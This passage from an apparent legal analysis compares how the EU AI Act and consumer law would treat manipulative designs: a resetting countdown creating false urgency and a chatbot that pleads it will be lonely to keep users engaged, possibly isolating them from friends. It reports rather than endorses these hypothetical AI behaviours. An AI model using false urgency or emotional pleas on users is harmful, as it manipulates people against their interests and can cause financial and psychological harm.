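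The AI Act and consumer law treat two of the earlier test cases differently. Suppose a countdown that restarts whenever the page reloads persuades a shopper to pay €30 for a subscription they would otherwise have skipped. Consumer law already blacklists false claims that an offer is available only for a very limited time, when a trader uses them to get an immediate decision, and the authority doesn't have to prove that the shopper lost anything. The Digital Fairness Act would keep the substance of the existing rules, and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that this act would also ban false claims that a product is almost sold out.

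The AI Act doesn't apply if a simple script runs the countdown. If an AI system runs it, the technique is deceptive, but a loss of €30 is unlikely to be significant. A million such shoppers would lose €30 million in total. The guidelines take scale into account, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the effect on each individual must still be material and significant.

The chatbot that says it will be lonely is harder to classify under consumer law. An authority might treat the plea as manipulative under the proposed Article 10, or as an addictive feature that needs only an off switch under Article 17. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that it is unclear how the proposal's bans relate to Article 17, and worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence. The AI Act would ban the plea if it led to significant psychological harm, for example by gradually isolating the user from friends.

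| Case | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Consumer law, including the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown sells a €30 subscription | Probably allowed | Banned |
| AI-run countdown sells a loan that ruins the borrower | Probably banned | Banned |
| Plea keeps a user talking for ten more minutes | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Plea isolates a user over several months | Banned if an authority can establish the likely cause | Unclear |

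Anthropic's constitution is stricter than the AI Act on both designs. It bars businesses from using Claude to manipulate users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting emotions. Claude would have to refuse to invent the deadline or make the plea even if the likely harm was small.

Suppose that after six months the user prefers the chatbot's company to their friends' and likes being told it missed them, so they won't use an off switch. The AI Act could still apply, because the user's satisfaction isn't a defence, but the authority would have to decide that a life the user says they enjoy is significantly harming them.
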